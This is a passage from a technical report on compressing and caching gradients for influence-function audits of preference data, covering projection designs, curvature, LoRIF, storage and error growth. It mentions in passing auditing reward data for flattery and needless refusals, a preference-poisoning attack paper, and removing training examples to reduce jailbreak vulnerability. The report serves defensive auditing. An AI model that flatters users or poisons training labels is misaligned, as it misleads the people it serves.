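standard deviation ≈ √((1 + ρ²)/k)

For unrelated vectors, ρ is 0 and the error is about 1/√k, which is 0.031 for k = 1,024 and 0.004 for k = 65,536. A single drive would fit 8 MB per gradient, enough for 4 million 16-bit numbers, which would reduce the error to 0.0005.

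Halving the error takes four times the storage. The error also doesn't shrink when the true similarity is small, so with 1,024 numbers per gradient, a true cosine of 0.01 can't be distinguished from noise. Ranking also picks out the largest errors, which among a million pairs are several times the standard deviation.

### Five ways to project

The designs in use differ mainly in how much memory and arithmetic they need. The table gives approximate figures for one 4,096 × 14,336 layer, a pair with 1,000 tokens and an output of 4,096 numbers:

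| Design | Random numbers | Operations per pair | Needs the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | Yes |
| Two-sided, 64 × 64 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | No |
| Permute and bin | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁷ | Yes |
| Sparse, two outputs per entry | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ or fewer | Yes |
| Random mask | 4.1 × 10³ | 4.1 × 10⁶ | No |

Building the full gradient of this layer takes another 5.9 × 10¹⁰ operations.

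**Dense projection**, the textbook version, mixes every input into every output. *TRAK* (2023) uses it with random signs or normally distributed numbers. A matrix that reduces 300 million weights to 1,024 numbers would take up more than a terabyte, so TRAK's software generates the coefficients as needed instead of storing them. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) notes that the running time then grows in proportion to k, and that a fast version needs specially written GPU code. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, projecting a 7-billion-entry gradient to 65,536 numbers would take over two seconds, about 20 times as long as computing the gradient. Projecting a 42-million-entry adapter gradient would take about 14 milliseconds, which is practical.

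**Two-sided projection** uses the outer-product form of a linear layer's gradient. One small random matrix shortens the layer's inputs, another shortens its output gradients, and the program takes the outer product of the shortened vectors. For this layer, it needs about 200,000 times fewer random numbers than a dense projection, and it never builds the full gradient. LoGra, introduced by Choe and colleagues, and TrackStar both use this method.

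However, it is less accurate for the same output size. If two pairs have identical inputs to a layer but unrelated output gradients, their true inner product is zero. Only the 64 numbers on the output side differ between the pairs, so the error is about 0.13, compared with 0.016 for a dense projection to 4,096 numbers. This case is plausible because pairs about the same subject probably have similar inputs in many layers. Using separate random matrices in each of a model's 200 or so layers averages out much of the error, but it does the same for dense projection.

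**Permute-and-bin compression**, or OPORP ("one permutation and one random projection"), shuffles a vector's entries, gives each a random sign, cuts the list into bins of equal size and adds up each bin. For example, if the shuffle leaves the order unchanged and the signs are +, −, +, +, bins of two turn u and v above into (1, 1) and (1, 3), whose inner product is 4. Min and colleagues applied OPORP to the per-pair gradients of their reward model, reducing each from 42 million entries (160 MB) to 65,536 (256 KB). The compressed gradients for a million pairs would take up 256 GB.

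*OPORP* (2023) also shows that dividing the estimate by the lengths of the two projected vectors makes its variance proportional to (1 − ρ²)² instead of 1 + ρ², which is 50 times smaller when ρ is 0.9. The variance doesn't improve when ρ is 0, so this helps to rank pairs that closely match a query but not to separate weak matches from noise. According to *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (2023), using equal-sized bins also multiplies the variance by (d − k)/(d − 1). This factor is 0.998 for Min and colleagues' gradients, so it makes no practical difference.

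**Sparse projection** sends each gradient entry to a few randomly chosen outputs and skips entries that are zero. *GraSS* (2025) observes that many entries are zero in networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. This helps less with preference pairs for current language models, because most of these models use smooth activations and a pair's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, so an entry is zero only if it is zero for every token. GraSS also drops some of the gradient's entries before projecting it, which works even when few entries are zero.

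A **random mask** keeps only a fixed random subset of the entries. It needs the least computation of the designs, and if the entries are all of similar size, its error is again about 1/√k. But if the same 1% of entries account for the entire length of both gradients, the error is ten times larger, because most of the mask's k positions fall on zeros. The designs that mix entries don't have this weakness.

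### Estimating curvature before or after projection

The 1/√k formula applies to plain inner products, but an influence score also contains an inverse curvature matrix. LoGra and TrackStar save memory by estimating this matrix from the projected gradients. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) points out that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss result doesn't cover this step, because projection changes the matrix that gets inverted.

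They prove that, without damping, a projection preserves influence scores only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which could be a million for a million preference pairs. With damping λ, the requirement is milder. The necessary k is proportional to the effective dimension divided by ε², where

effective dimension = sum over all eigenvalues c of c/(c + λ)

Each eigenvalue much larger than λ adds about 1 to the effective dimension, and each much smaller eigenvalue adds almost nothing. For a curvature matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and 999,000 of 0.001, the effective dimension is about 10,800 when λ is 0.1 and about 500,000 when λ is 0.001.

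In Hu and colleagues' experiments on three small image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples, a k of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to approach the best attainable linear datamodeling score (LDS). If that range carried over, the imaginary dataset would need between 108,000 and 1.1 million numbers per pair at the higher damping, and between 5 and 50 million at the lower. Raising λ reduces the k needed but can also lower the LDS. In the experiments, heavy damping made the projected scores agree closely with the unprojected ones, but the LDS was highest at an intermediate λ. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing λ by its LDS on validation data, using a large k, and then looking for the smallest k that is still accurate at that λ.

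For two-sided projection, the requirement applies to each side separately, so the total size grows as 1/ε⁴. Queries add another error because part of a query's gradient usually lies outside the span of the pairs' gradients. When the curvature is built from the pairs' gradients, that part doesn't affect the exact scores, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient, which adds an error to the projected scores that shrinks as 1/√k.

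The alternative is to apply the curvature before projecting. Multiplying both the query gradient and the per-pair gradients by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix turns the influence score into a plain inner product, so the 1/√k formula holds. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with K-FAC factors estimated at full size. They also tested a combined version that folds the inverse square roots into the two small matrices of a two-sided projection, which avoids ever building a full gradient. The two versions ranked training sentences similarly, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. Of the ten top-ranked sentences, 55.9% contained the grammatical feature in question with separate steps, and 54.1% with the combined version. Adding EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction to the separate steps raised the share only to 56.1%, and since the factors were at full size, compression can't explain the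 small gain.

These methods still need enough memory for full-size factors, which take 108 GB for Mistral-7B's feed-forward layers, but they save disk space. They also seem safer than compressing the queries. Keeping full per-pair gradients and storing each query gradient as a rank-32 matrix gave rankings that correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other two schemes, although this comparison used just 16 queries per grammatical feature.

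### Why Adam's scaling must come before projection

For two parameters whose gradients are typically around 0.01 and 1, Adam's scaling turns the gradient (1, 1) into (100, 1) and (2, 0) into (200, 0). A projection that adds the two entries of the unscaled gradient gives 2 in both cases, so later scaling cannot recover whether the result should be 101 or 200.

Projection therefore doesn't commute with Adam's scaling, so a program has to scale the gradient before projecting it, as LESS does. This is easy in designs that start from the full gradient, but it doesn't work with two-sided projection, because dividing every entry by a different number destroys the outer-product form. TrackStar's original version avoids this problem by using Adafactor, an optimizer that keeps one average for each row and one for each column of a weight matrix, so the scaling splits into one part for the inputs and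 another for the output gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues and Quirke and colleagues left out the scaling step.

With a random mask, each number is still a single entry of the original gradient, so the program can look up that entry's running averages. Liu and colleagues use masks for this reason in their reduced version of AdamW-influence, which has to track both averages through every update. They draw ten masks that don't overlap, compute the scores with each, and average them.

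### The dattri-LLM comparison

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of how compression affects accuracy. They trained all the weights of three models on 512 sequences of Wikipedia text, each 128 tokens long, in a single pass of 16 AdamW updates on batches of 32. They then measured the effects of 50 randomly chosen sequences by trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which took 50 more runs. For each of 64 held-out query sequences, they computed the Spearman correlation between the predicted effects of the 50 removals and the measured changes in loss, then averaged the 64 correlations.

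The table shows these averages. The times are for scoring all 64 queries on one B200 GPU and exclude training. A dash means the method ran out of memory or disk space, or couldn't work with the training software.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
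| AdamW-influence, masks of 512 per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, two-sided projection to 64 × 64 | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| EK-FAC, full gradients (Bergson) | 0.681 (171 s) | 0.432 (4,560 s) | – |
| MAGIC (Bergson) | 0.833 (1,265 s) | – | – |
| SOURCE (Bergson) | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |
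| TrackStar (Bergson) | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

Projection made little difference to EK-FAC on the two smaller models. On OLMo, it made EK-FAC 27 times faster but lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303.

The differences on the smaller models are too small to interpret. Two libraries' versions of full EK-FAC differ by 0.017 on GPT-2, which is half the apparent gain from projection. A correlation of 0.35 over 50 items has a standard error of about 0.13. Averaging over 64 queries reduces this error, but less than it could, because the queries all share the same 50 removals. Comparing two methods on the same removals cancels some of the noise, so the drop of 0.099 on OLMo may well be real, though it comes from one training run of one model.

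If it is real, the width of the layers could explain it. Projecting to 64 numbers per side reduces GPT-2's 768 dimensions by a factor of 12 and OLMo's 4,096 by a factor of 64. That shouldn't affect plain inner products, whose error doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions. It could affect the curvature, which the projected version of EK-FAC estimates entirely within the 64 dimensions on each side. Under Hu and colleagues' analysis, 64 could be adequate for a narrow layer and too few for a wide one with a larger effective dimension. However, Liu and colleagues didn't measure effective dimensions, and OLMo also comes from a different model family.

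On OLMo, TrackStar also uses projected gradients and scored 0.374, close to full EK-FAC, which suggests that compressing the gradients loses fairly little accuracy. The masks are stronger evidence. Even the small ones, which keep 5,120 entries per layer across all ten masks, did slightly better than full EK-FAC on OLMo, and the larger ones did much better. Accounting for the training run and the optimizer mattered more here than keeping every entry of the gradient. Masks do lose some accuracy, since on GPT-2, the only model where full AdamW-influence fitted in memory, the larger masks scored 0.762, compared with 0.845 for the full method.

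A dataset of 512 sequences is also an easy case for projection. Their gradients span at most 512 directions in any layer, and 4,096 numbers are enough to keep those apart. A million preference pairs could span far more directions than that. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues used the same GPT-2 model with about 233,000 training examples and varied the size of the projection:

| Share of each side kept | Numbers per example | LoGra, LDS | TrackStar, LDS |
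|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 83,000 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| 1/16 | 332,000 | 0.214 | 0.180 |
| 1/8 | 1.3 million | 0.312 | 0.262 |

Full EK-FAC reached 0.394. Liu and colleagues' 64 × 64 projection lies between the last two rows for GPT-2's square layers, yet it showed no loss in their test. The two experiments use different accuracy measures, and EK-FAC's curvature estimate differs from LoGra's, so projection doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.312 and 0.394. But LoGra's own score more than doubles as the projection grows, even though 1/√k is already only 0.003 in the first row, so the simple error formula badly underestimates the accuracy loss from projection here. A small model also seems able to lose a lot of accuracy when the dataset is large, so the 512-sequence result is weak evidence that projection would be safe in a small-model audit of a million pairs.

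### Projecting a preference pair

When a pair's two responses are nearly identical, the gradients of their scores, u and v, almost cancel in ∇m = u − v, and it might seem that projecting them separately would bury the small remainder in noise. It doesn't, because projection is linear:

P(u − v) = Pu − Pv

Projecting u and v and then subtracting gives the same vector as subtracting first and then projecting. The error is therefore proportional to the length of ∇m, not to the much greater lengths of u and v, so two near-identical responses are no harder to handle than two dissimilar ones if the angle between ∇m and the query is the same.

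This depends on using the same random matrix for both responses. If u and v have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, ∇m has length 0.14. With a shared matrix and k = 4,096, the error against an unrelated query of length 1 is about 0.002. With a different matrix for each response, the errors no longer cancel and total 0.022, ten times as much. Liu and colleagues' software uses the same random seed for a given layer across all the gradients it will compare.

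Rounding can also prevent the cancellation. Storing a number in the 16-bit format bfloat16 typically changes it by about 0.2%. If the cosine similarity is 0.9999, then ∇m is 0.014 long, and storing Pu and Pv separately in that format adds an error of roughly a sixth of that length. Subtracting at higher precision and rounding afterwards avoids this. Storing the responses separately is still attractive when a dataset compares several responses to each prompt, since four vectors can represent six pairs, but the vectors then need more than 16 bits per number.

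The order does matter for any step that isn't linear, such as scaling gradients to length 1. If v points the same way as u and is twice as long, ∇m is as long as u, but scaling both to length 1 before subtracting gives zero. Scaling after subtracting keeps the direction, but gives a pair of near-duplicates the same weight as a pair with a real difference. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten sentences ranked highest for each fact, 22% were fragments without a finite verb (e.g. "Buenos Aires, October 23."). They attribute this to the scaling, which magnifies a single mention in a very short text. A preference audit that ranks by cosine similarity should record the length of ∇m before scaling, so that a reviewer can tell when the two responses in a high-ranking pair barely differ.

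## Caching gradients for repeated questions

The gradient of a preference pair doesn't depend on the query, so an auditor who has computed it once to look for flattery could reuse it to look for needless refusals. Caching uncompressed gradients saves no time, because they take longer to read from disk than to recompute. Compressed gradients are faster to read than to recompute. A program can read a 256 KB projected gradient in under a tenth of a millisecond, while recomputing an adapter gradient takes about 70 milliseconds.

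### Streaming or storing

Streaming avoids storing the per-pair gradients. The auditor chooses all the queries first, applies the inverse curvature to each query gradient and keeps the results in GPU memory. The program then goes through the pairs once, compares each pair's gradient with every query, records the scores and discards the gradient. For 20 queries and 3 million pairs, the scores take up 240 MB. Quirke and colleagues' library, Bergson, supports both streaming and an on-disk store. They point out that streaming can handle datasets of any size without lossy compression of the gradients.

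GPU memory limits streaming. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each full query gradient takes another 14 GB, so an 80 GB GPU has room for about four beside the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reduced this by storing each layer's query gradient as a rank-32 matrix, which takes 100 times fewer numbers for a 4,096 × 14,336 layer. On a 52-billion-parameter model, the resulting scores correlated closely with the uncompressed ones, although Sindlinger and colleagues later had much poorer results with the same rank. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used a faster version of this compression because more than one pass over its pretraining sample was impractical. Rank-16 adapters mostly remove the memory limit, because each query gradient takes only 160 MB and hundreds fit.

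An option that needs less compute is to calculate gradients only for examples that share words with the query. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* tried this with the 10,000 best matches, and warns that this filter hides cases where a model generalises between texts with little wording in common. Flattery is likely to be one of those cases.

A gradient cache lets the auditor choose queries after the per-pair gradients have been computed. The program computes each of these gradients once, compresses it and writes it to disk. To answer a new query, it computes the query gradient, compresses it in the same way and reads the cache once. Bergson can also build an index for approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest matches without comparing the query with every stored gradient.

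### When a cache pays for itself

Let S be the time for one pass that computes every per-pair gradient, B the extra time needed to compress and write the gradients and fit the curvature, and L the time to answer one round of queries from the cache. A round is any set of queries that the auditor can put together before looking at the results. For R rounds:

streaming takes R × S

caching takes S + B + R × L

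The two are equal when

R = (S + B) / (S − L)

For 3 million pairs of 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model with adapters, S is about 57 GPU-hours and L is a few minutes. If B is a tenth of S, the break-even point is 1.1 rounds, so the cache saves time overall by the end of the second round. Even if B were as large as S, the break-even point would be two rounds. Measured values of B look small. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues built caches of 2.2 million examples for a model of this size. The smallest cache took 68 hours to build and the largest took 72, which suggests that nearly all the time was spent computing gradients.

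Whether a gradient store is worthwhile therefore depends on the number of rounds. Quirke and colleagues recommend one when there are many queries, but 200 queries chosen in advance take only one round if they fit in memory. An auditor who reads the top pairs for "flattery", finds that they are mostly about enthusiasm, and rewrites the query twice can need three rounds for three queries, and real audits probably look more like this.

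The formula compares only time, and a cache usually gives less accurate scores. An auditor can recover some of the accuracy by using the cache to shortlist pairs and then recomputing their full gradients. For 10,000 pairs, this takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, but it doesn't recover pairs that the cache ranked too low to make the shortlist.

### How LoRIF compresses the store

LoRIF (Li et al., January 2026) starts from two-sided projection. In the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B, shrinking each side of the gradient matrix to a sixteenth leaves a 256 × 688 matrix per example, or 176,128 numbers. LoRIF reduces both the storage for these matrices and the memory needed for the curvature.

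For the storage, it replaces each projected matrix M with an outer product:

M ≈ uvᵀ

The vectors u and v together have 944 entries, 187 times fewer than M. To find them, the program starts with a random v, computes u = Mv and then v = Mᵀu, rescales, and repeats this eight times, which brings out the strongest pattern in the matrix. The inner product of two examples' gradients is then (u·u′)(v·v′), which the program can compute without rebuilding either matrix. A rank-c version stores c such pairs of vectors.

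This works to the extent that an example's tokens push a layer in similar directions. For OLMo-3-7B, one pair of vectors captured 39% of the squared length of a typical attention gradient and 31% of a feed-forward one. For Apertus-70B, it captured 74% and 55%.

The curvature matrix is GᵀG plus damping λ, where each row of G is one example's projected gradient. For the layer above, it would have 31 billion entries and fill 124 GB. LoRIF computes a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) of G, which finds the r perpendicular directions e₁ to eᵣ along which the gradients are largest, and the curvature κᵢ along each. The Woodbury identity then gives the inverse directly:

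(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ) [I − Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ], where wᵢ = κᵢ/(κᵢ + λ)

Along eᵢ, the bracketed term equals λ/(κᵢ + λ), so the inverse is 1/(κᵢ + λ), the correct value. In every other direction the inverse is 1/λ, as if the curvature there were zero. With r = 256, storing the directions for this layer takes 180 MB.

DataInf uses the same identity for one example at a time, whereas LoRIF corrects all r directions together. For a query gradient q and an example's gradient g, the score is, up to sign,

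(1/λ) [q·g − Σᵢ wᵢ (eᵢ·q)(eᵢ·g)]

Leaving out the weaker directions does little harm if their curvature is well below λ, because their weights wᵢ would be close to zero.

### What LoRIF gains and loses

Li and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, with 233,000 training examples, also included LoRIF. The table sets its results beside LoGra's and adds the storage and the time for a batch of 487 queries. LoGra stores the projected matrices whole. (A GiB is about 1.07 GB.)

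| Method | Share of each side kept | Rank stored | Storage | Time per batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 1/32 | Full | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF | 1/16 | 1 | 4 GiB | 3 s | 0.139 |
| LoGra | 1/16 | Full | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF | 1/4 | 1 | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoGra | 1/8 | Full | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 1/4 | 32 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| Truncated SVD only | 1/4 | Full | 2,298 GiB | 1,548 s | 0.388 |
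| EK-FAC, no gradient store | All | – | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |

At low and medium accuracy, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGra's storage for the same LDS. At the highest accuracy, LoRIF needs rank 32 and saves almost no storage.

Rank-one storage loses a lot of accuracy if the projection stays the same size. When a sixteenth of each side is kept, the truncated SVD alone lowers the LDS from 0.214 to 0.208, and adding rank-one storage lowers it to 0.139. LoRIF makes up for this by keeping more of each side, which is possible because rank-one storage takes less disk space. Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of disk space, a larger projection improved accuracy more than a higher rank did.

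The same trade-off lies behind LoRIF's best-known timing. With an eighth of each side kept, LoGra took 211 seconds to score 1,000 queries against the 233,000 examples, and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. Rank-one storage cut the total to 11 seconds, and the truncated SVD cut it to 7. But rank-one storage at this projection size had an LDS of only 0.187, against LoGra's 0.312, so the thirtyfold speed-up isn't free. (Elsewhere Li and colleagues give 73 seconds for rank-one storage alone, so the middle figure is uncertain.)

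For larger models, where repeated retraining was out of reach, they used the tail-patch test, scored by the rise in the probability of the query's text. Each batch had 1,000 queries:

| Model and data | Method | Share of each side kept | Storage | Time per batch | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGra | 1/128 | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| | LoRIF | 1/128 | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
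| | LoRIF | 1/16 | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGra | 1/512 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| | LoRIF | 1/256 | 334 GiB | 222 s | 0.26% |
| | LoRIF | 1/64 | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

All the LoRIF rows use rank one. The Apertus caches took 180 to 200 hours to build on two H200 GPUs, even though Li and colleagues cut each example to 512 tokens. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the top-ranked example for each query. On Apertus, it rated LoRIF's top example completely irrelevant for 16% of queries and LoGra's for 41%.

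These runs show that a cache of several million examples is practical for a 70-billion-parameter model. But the examples were single supervised conversations, and preference pairs may compress less well. Suppose the projected gradients of the chosen and rejected responses share a strong pattern of size 10, and each also has a different weak pattern of size 1. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes the strong pattern and leaves two weak ones of equal size, so a rank-one approximation keeps only half of the squared length. Factorising each gradient before subtracting would be worse, because both factorisations would keep only the strong pattern and their difference would be zero. Nobody has published how much of the squared length a rank-one approximation keeps for real preference pairs. Checking this on a thousand pairs would take minutes and should be done before building a large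 cache.

### Dropping the curvature, or most of the bits

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF further. They projected each layer's gradient to 32 × 32, stored it as 64 numbers instead of 1,024, used only the last four transformer blocks, and left out the curvature. Eight H100 GPUs processed 939,343 supervised examples in about an hour. Removing the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe responses made the retrained models up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack.

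Curvature changes the ranking, so Reddy and colleagues give a weak reason for dropping it when they argue that they only need a ranking. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, LoGra's LDS, which depends only on ranks, fell from 0.312 to 0.058 without curvature. The tail-patch score on OLMo fell less, from 0.55% to 0.41%. The retraining result shows that plain gradient similarity can find useful groups of examples, but dropping curvature is riskier for an audit that depends on individual pairs.

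Another way to save space is to store fewer bits per number. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) reduced each of the 8,192 numbers in the projected adapter gradients that LESS uses to select training data from 16 bits to one. This shrank the store for 270,000 examples from 16.5 GB to 1.0 GB. Average scores on three benchmarks for models trained on the selected data fell from 71.3% to 70.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 66.2% to 65.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Those drops are within the variation between runs, but so is much of the advantage over random selection, which scored 70.4% and 64.7%. The benchmarks therefore couldn't have detected a moderate loss of accuracy.

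In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) ask which k numbers per example best preserve influence scores when the queries are still unknown. If the goal is to minimize the worst error over all queries of a given size, averaged over the training examples, the best method is to multiply each gradient by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix and keep its components along the k directions where the resulting vectors are largest. Their method, EOGP, approximates this with EK-FAC, then stores only the sign of each component and one scale per layer.

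On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF with 1,536 KB. At 96 KB, LoGra's scores after one-bit rounding had a correlation of only 0.09 with its 16-bit scores, compared with 0.92 for EOGP. A likely reason for LoGra's low correlation is that it applies the inverse curvature after rounding, which magnifies the rounding errors in flat directions.

EOGP has two drawbacks for preference audits. First, it needs large shared matrices, which total 481 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model at 2,048 numbers per layer. By the same formula, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 240 GB, more than the 173 GB that 3 million compressed gradients would occupy. Second, it keeps the directions that matter most on average, which Heo and colleagues estimated from 10,000 conversations. A labelling error that affects one pair in 10,000 would appear about once in a sample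 of that size, and EOGP could easily discard its direction, whereas random projection treats rare and common directions alike.

### Storage for 3 million pairs

The table applies these formats to 3 million preference pairs. The last column assumes a reading speed of 3 GB a second, roughly what Li and colleagues' GPT-2 timings imply.

| Stored for each pair | Size per pair | 3 million pairs | One full read |
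|---|---|---|---|
| Raw adapter gradient, 42 million numbers | 160 MB | 480 TB | 44 hours |
| LoRIF, rank one, 1/16 of each side (as for OLMo-3-7B) | 316 KB | 948 GB | 5 minutes |
| 65,536 numbers at 32 bits | 256 KB | 768 GB | 4 minutes |
| 8,192 numbers at 16 bits | 16 KB | 49 GB | 16 seconds |
| 8,192 numbers at 1 bit | 1 KB | 3 GB | 1 second |

The raw gradients and the 256 KB format come from the reward-model study by Min and colleagues, who could compute influence scores from their compressed gradients within seconds. For datasets of this size, any of the compressed formats fits on one ordinary drive, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy.

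These figures are for one checkpoint, and a method that compares gradients at several checkpoints needs a vector for each. Ananta and colleagues' 16.5 GB is about four times what 270,000 vectors of this length require, which matches the four checkpoints used in LESS. With four checkpoints, the 49 GB in the table becomes 197 GB.

### When a cache becomes invalid

A stored gradient applies to one pair at one setting of the parameters. After further training, the auditor has to recompute every gradient for the new model. Comparing a new query with the cached gradients requires computing the query's gradient at the old checkpoint, so the developer must keep those weights.

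The query and the pairs must also use the same random projection. If their random matrices differ, the inner products average zero whatever the gradients are. *LESSER* (2026), which stores 8,192 numbers per example, draws its projection matrices once per model and uses them for both examples and queries. Liu and colleagues' software generates its matrices from a random seed, so an auditor who loses the seed can't compare new queries with the cached gradients.

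Methods that account for the optimizer need AdamW's running averages from the step at which the model saw the pair. Liu and colleagues' library can therefore write the cache during an ordinary training run, which also avoids a separate gradient pass. The cached gradients then come from many different points in training, which suits methods that follow the trajectory, but EK-FAC and LoRIF need every gradient computed at the same checkpoint.

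If the auditor stores m and ∇m for each pair, the cache still works after a switch to another loss that depends only on m, because the per-pair gradient is ∇m times a number that depends only on m. The auditor then recalculates the weights and refits the curvature from the stored vectors.

For DPO, the margin has some structure of its own. Let h be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the trained model, and h₀ the same difference under the reference model. Then

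m = β(h − h₀) and ∇m = β∇h

A cache of ∇h, h and h₀ is enough to compute the gradients for any value of β, and a new reference model requires only forward passes to recompute h₀. Changing β can reorder the scores considerably. If β falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the gradient of a pair with h − h₀ = 20 grows by 13%, while that of a pair with h − h₀ = 100 grows 74-fold.

| Change | What the auditor must redo |
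|---|---|
| New query | One query gradient |
| Different β, or another loss that depends only on m | Weights and curvature, from stored values |
| Different reference model | Forward passes of that model, then weights and curvature |
| Edited response | That pair's gradient |
| New projection seed | Every gradient |
| New checkpoint | Every gradient |

Recalculating for another β changes the loss but not the parameters, so the result doesn't describe a model trained with that β. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), for example, trained DPO models with β at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and auditing each model would require a separate cache.

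### Reversing a label without another backward pass

When an auditor finds a wrong label, the obvious repair is to reverse it. A cache of ∇m and m can estimate the effect of this too. Swapping the two responses turns m into −m and ∇m into −∇m. Substituting both into the formula for the per-pair gradient gives

original label: −σ(−m) ∇m

reversed label: σ(m) ∇m

Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the second gradient minus the first is ∇m. The auditor needs only the stored vector and one multiplication. This also works after random projection, which is linear, and with LoRIF's factors, since multiplying a matrix by a number doesn't change its rank. The method fails if the cache holds only gradients scaled to length 1. When labellers disagree, such as in a 60–40 split, the gradient is (σ(m) − p)∇m, where p is the share who preferred the response marked as chosen.

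The estimated effects on a query f follow directly:

deleting the pair: −(1/N) σ(−m) ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇m

reversing its label: −(1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇m

Reversing a label has a larger effect than deleting the pair, by a factor of 1/σ(−m). The factor is 1.1 at a margin of −2, where the model already disagrees with the label, 2 at a margin of 0, and 149 at a margin of 5. Leaving out the weight σ(−m) is the preference-pair version of the change Yu and colleagues made for facts, and by the second formula, the resulting scores estimate the effect of reversing a label. A pair that the model has memorised can therefore rank near the bottom for deletion and near the top for reversal. The Gauss–Newton curvature is the same for m and −m, so the auditor doesn't have to refit it.

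All of this holds only at the stored parameters. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that for log-linear policies, whose margins are linear in the parameters, reversing a label shifts the gradient by the same vector at any parameters. For other policies, including language models, the shift is still exact but changes with the parameters. The cached value therefore predicts the effect of reversing the label and continuing training from this checkpoint. A model trained on the reversed label from the start would have reached different parameters, with a different ∇m for every pair.

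## How errors grow with the number of pairs

The top of a long ranking is less reliable than the top of a short one. Suppose an auditor reads the 500 pairs with the highest estimated scores, and the estimated and exact scores jointly follow a bell curve. If their correlation is 0.26, about what EK-FAC achieved in Quirke and colleagues' comparison, 63 of those pairs belong to the true top 500 in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, but only about 4 do in a dataset of a million. With a correlation of 0.9, the numbers are roughly 320 and 210. The overlap shrinks even though the correlation is the same, because 500 pairs are the top 5% of the smaller dataset but the top 0.05% of the larger one.

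### The largest of a million errors

Random projection to 8,192 numbers, the size LESS uses, gives each cosine similarity an error with a standard deviation of 1/√k, or 0.011. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9 standard deviations, or 0.043, and the largest of a million is about 4.9, or 0.054. The maximum grows slowly, but the number of false matches grows in proportion to the dataset:

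| True cosine of a relevant pair | Unrelated pairs above it, of 10,000 | Unrelated pairs above it, of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 35,000 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 0.04 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 3 |

Attribution papers mostly report rankings rather than raw cosines, so it is hard to say where real preference pairs fall in this table. As a rough guide, suppose flattery accounts for 5% of the squared length of both a pair's gradient and the query gradient, and the remaining parts are unrelated to each other. Their cosine is then √0.05 × √0.05 = 0.05, about the size of the largest error. Averaging the query over 100 test prompts mostly cancels the prompts' unrelated parts and raises the cosine to about 0.2, without enlarging the cache.

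The errors aren't fully independent, because every pair goes through the same random matrix. With a dense projection, if two pairs are unrelated to the query, the correlation between their errors equals the cosine between their gradients. Pairs on different subjects therefore have nearly independent errors. A thousand near-copies of one template share almost the same error, so a single unlucky draw can lift all of them into the top list, where they look like a real pattern. The million pairs then behave like a smaller number of independent draws, so 0.054 is probably a little too high for the largest error. With two-sided projection, the estimate can instead be too low, because multiplying random factors from two sides makes very large errors more common than a bell curve predicts.

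Longer projections don't remove the noise that comes from the random seed. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applied MAGIC to 72 documents and repeated the training with different seeds, because the scores depend on the order in which the model sees the documents. Pilot work had suggested that scores from a single seed can contain noise that internal checks don't detect. MAGIC is almost exact for any one run, so this noise is real variation between runs. An auditor who wants to predict a new run has to average the scores over several seeds.

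### Many pairs that teach the same thing

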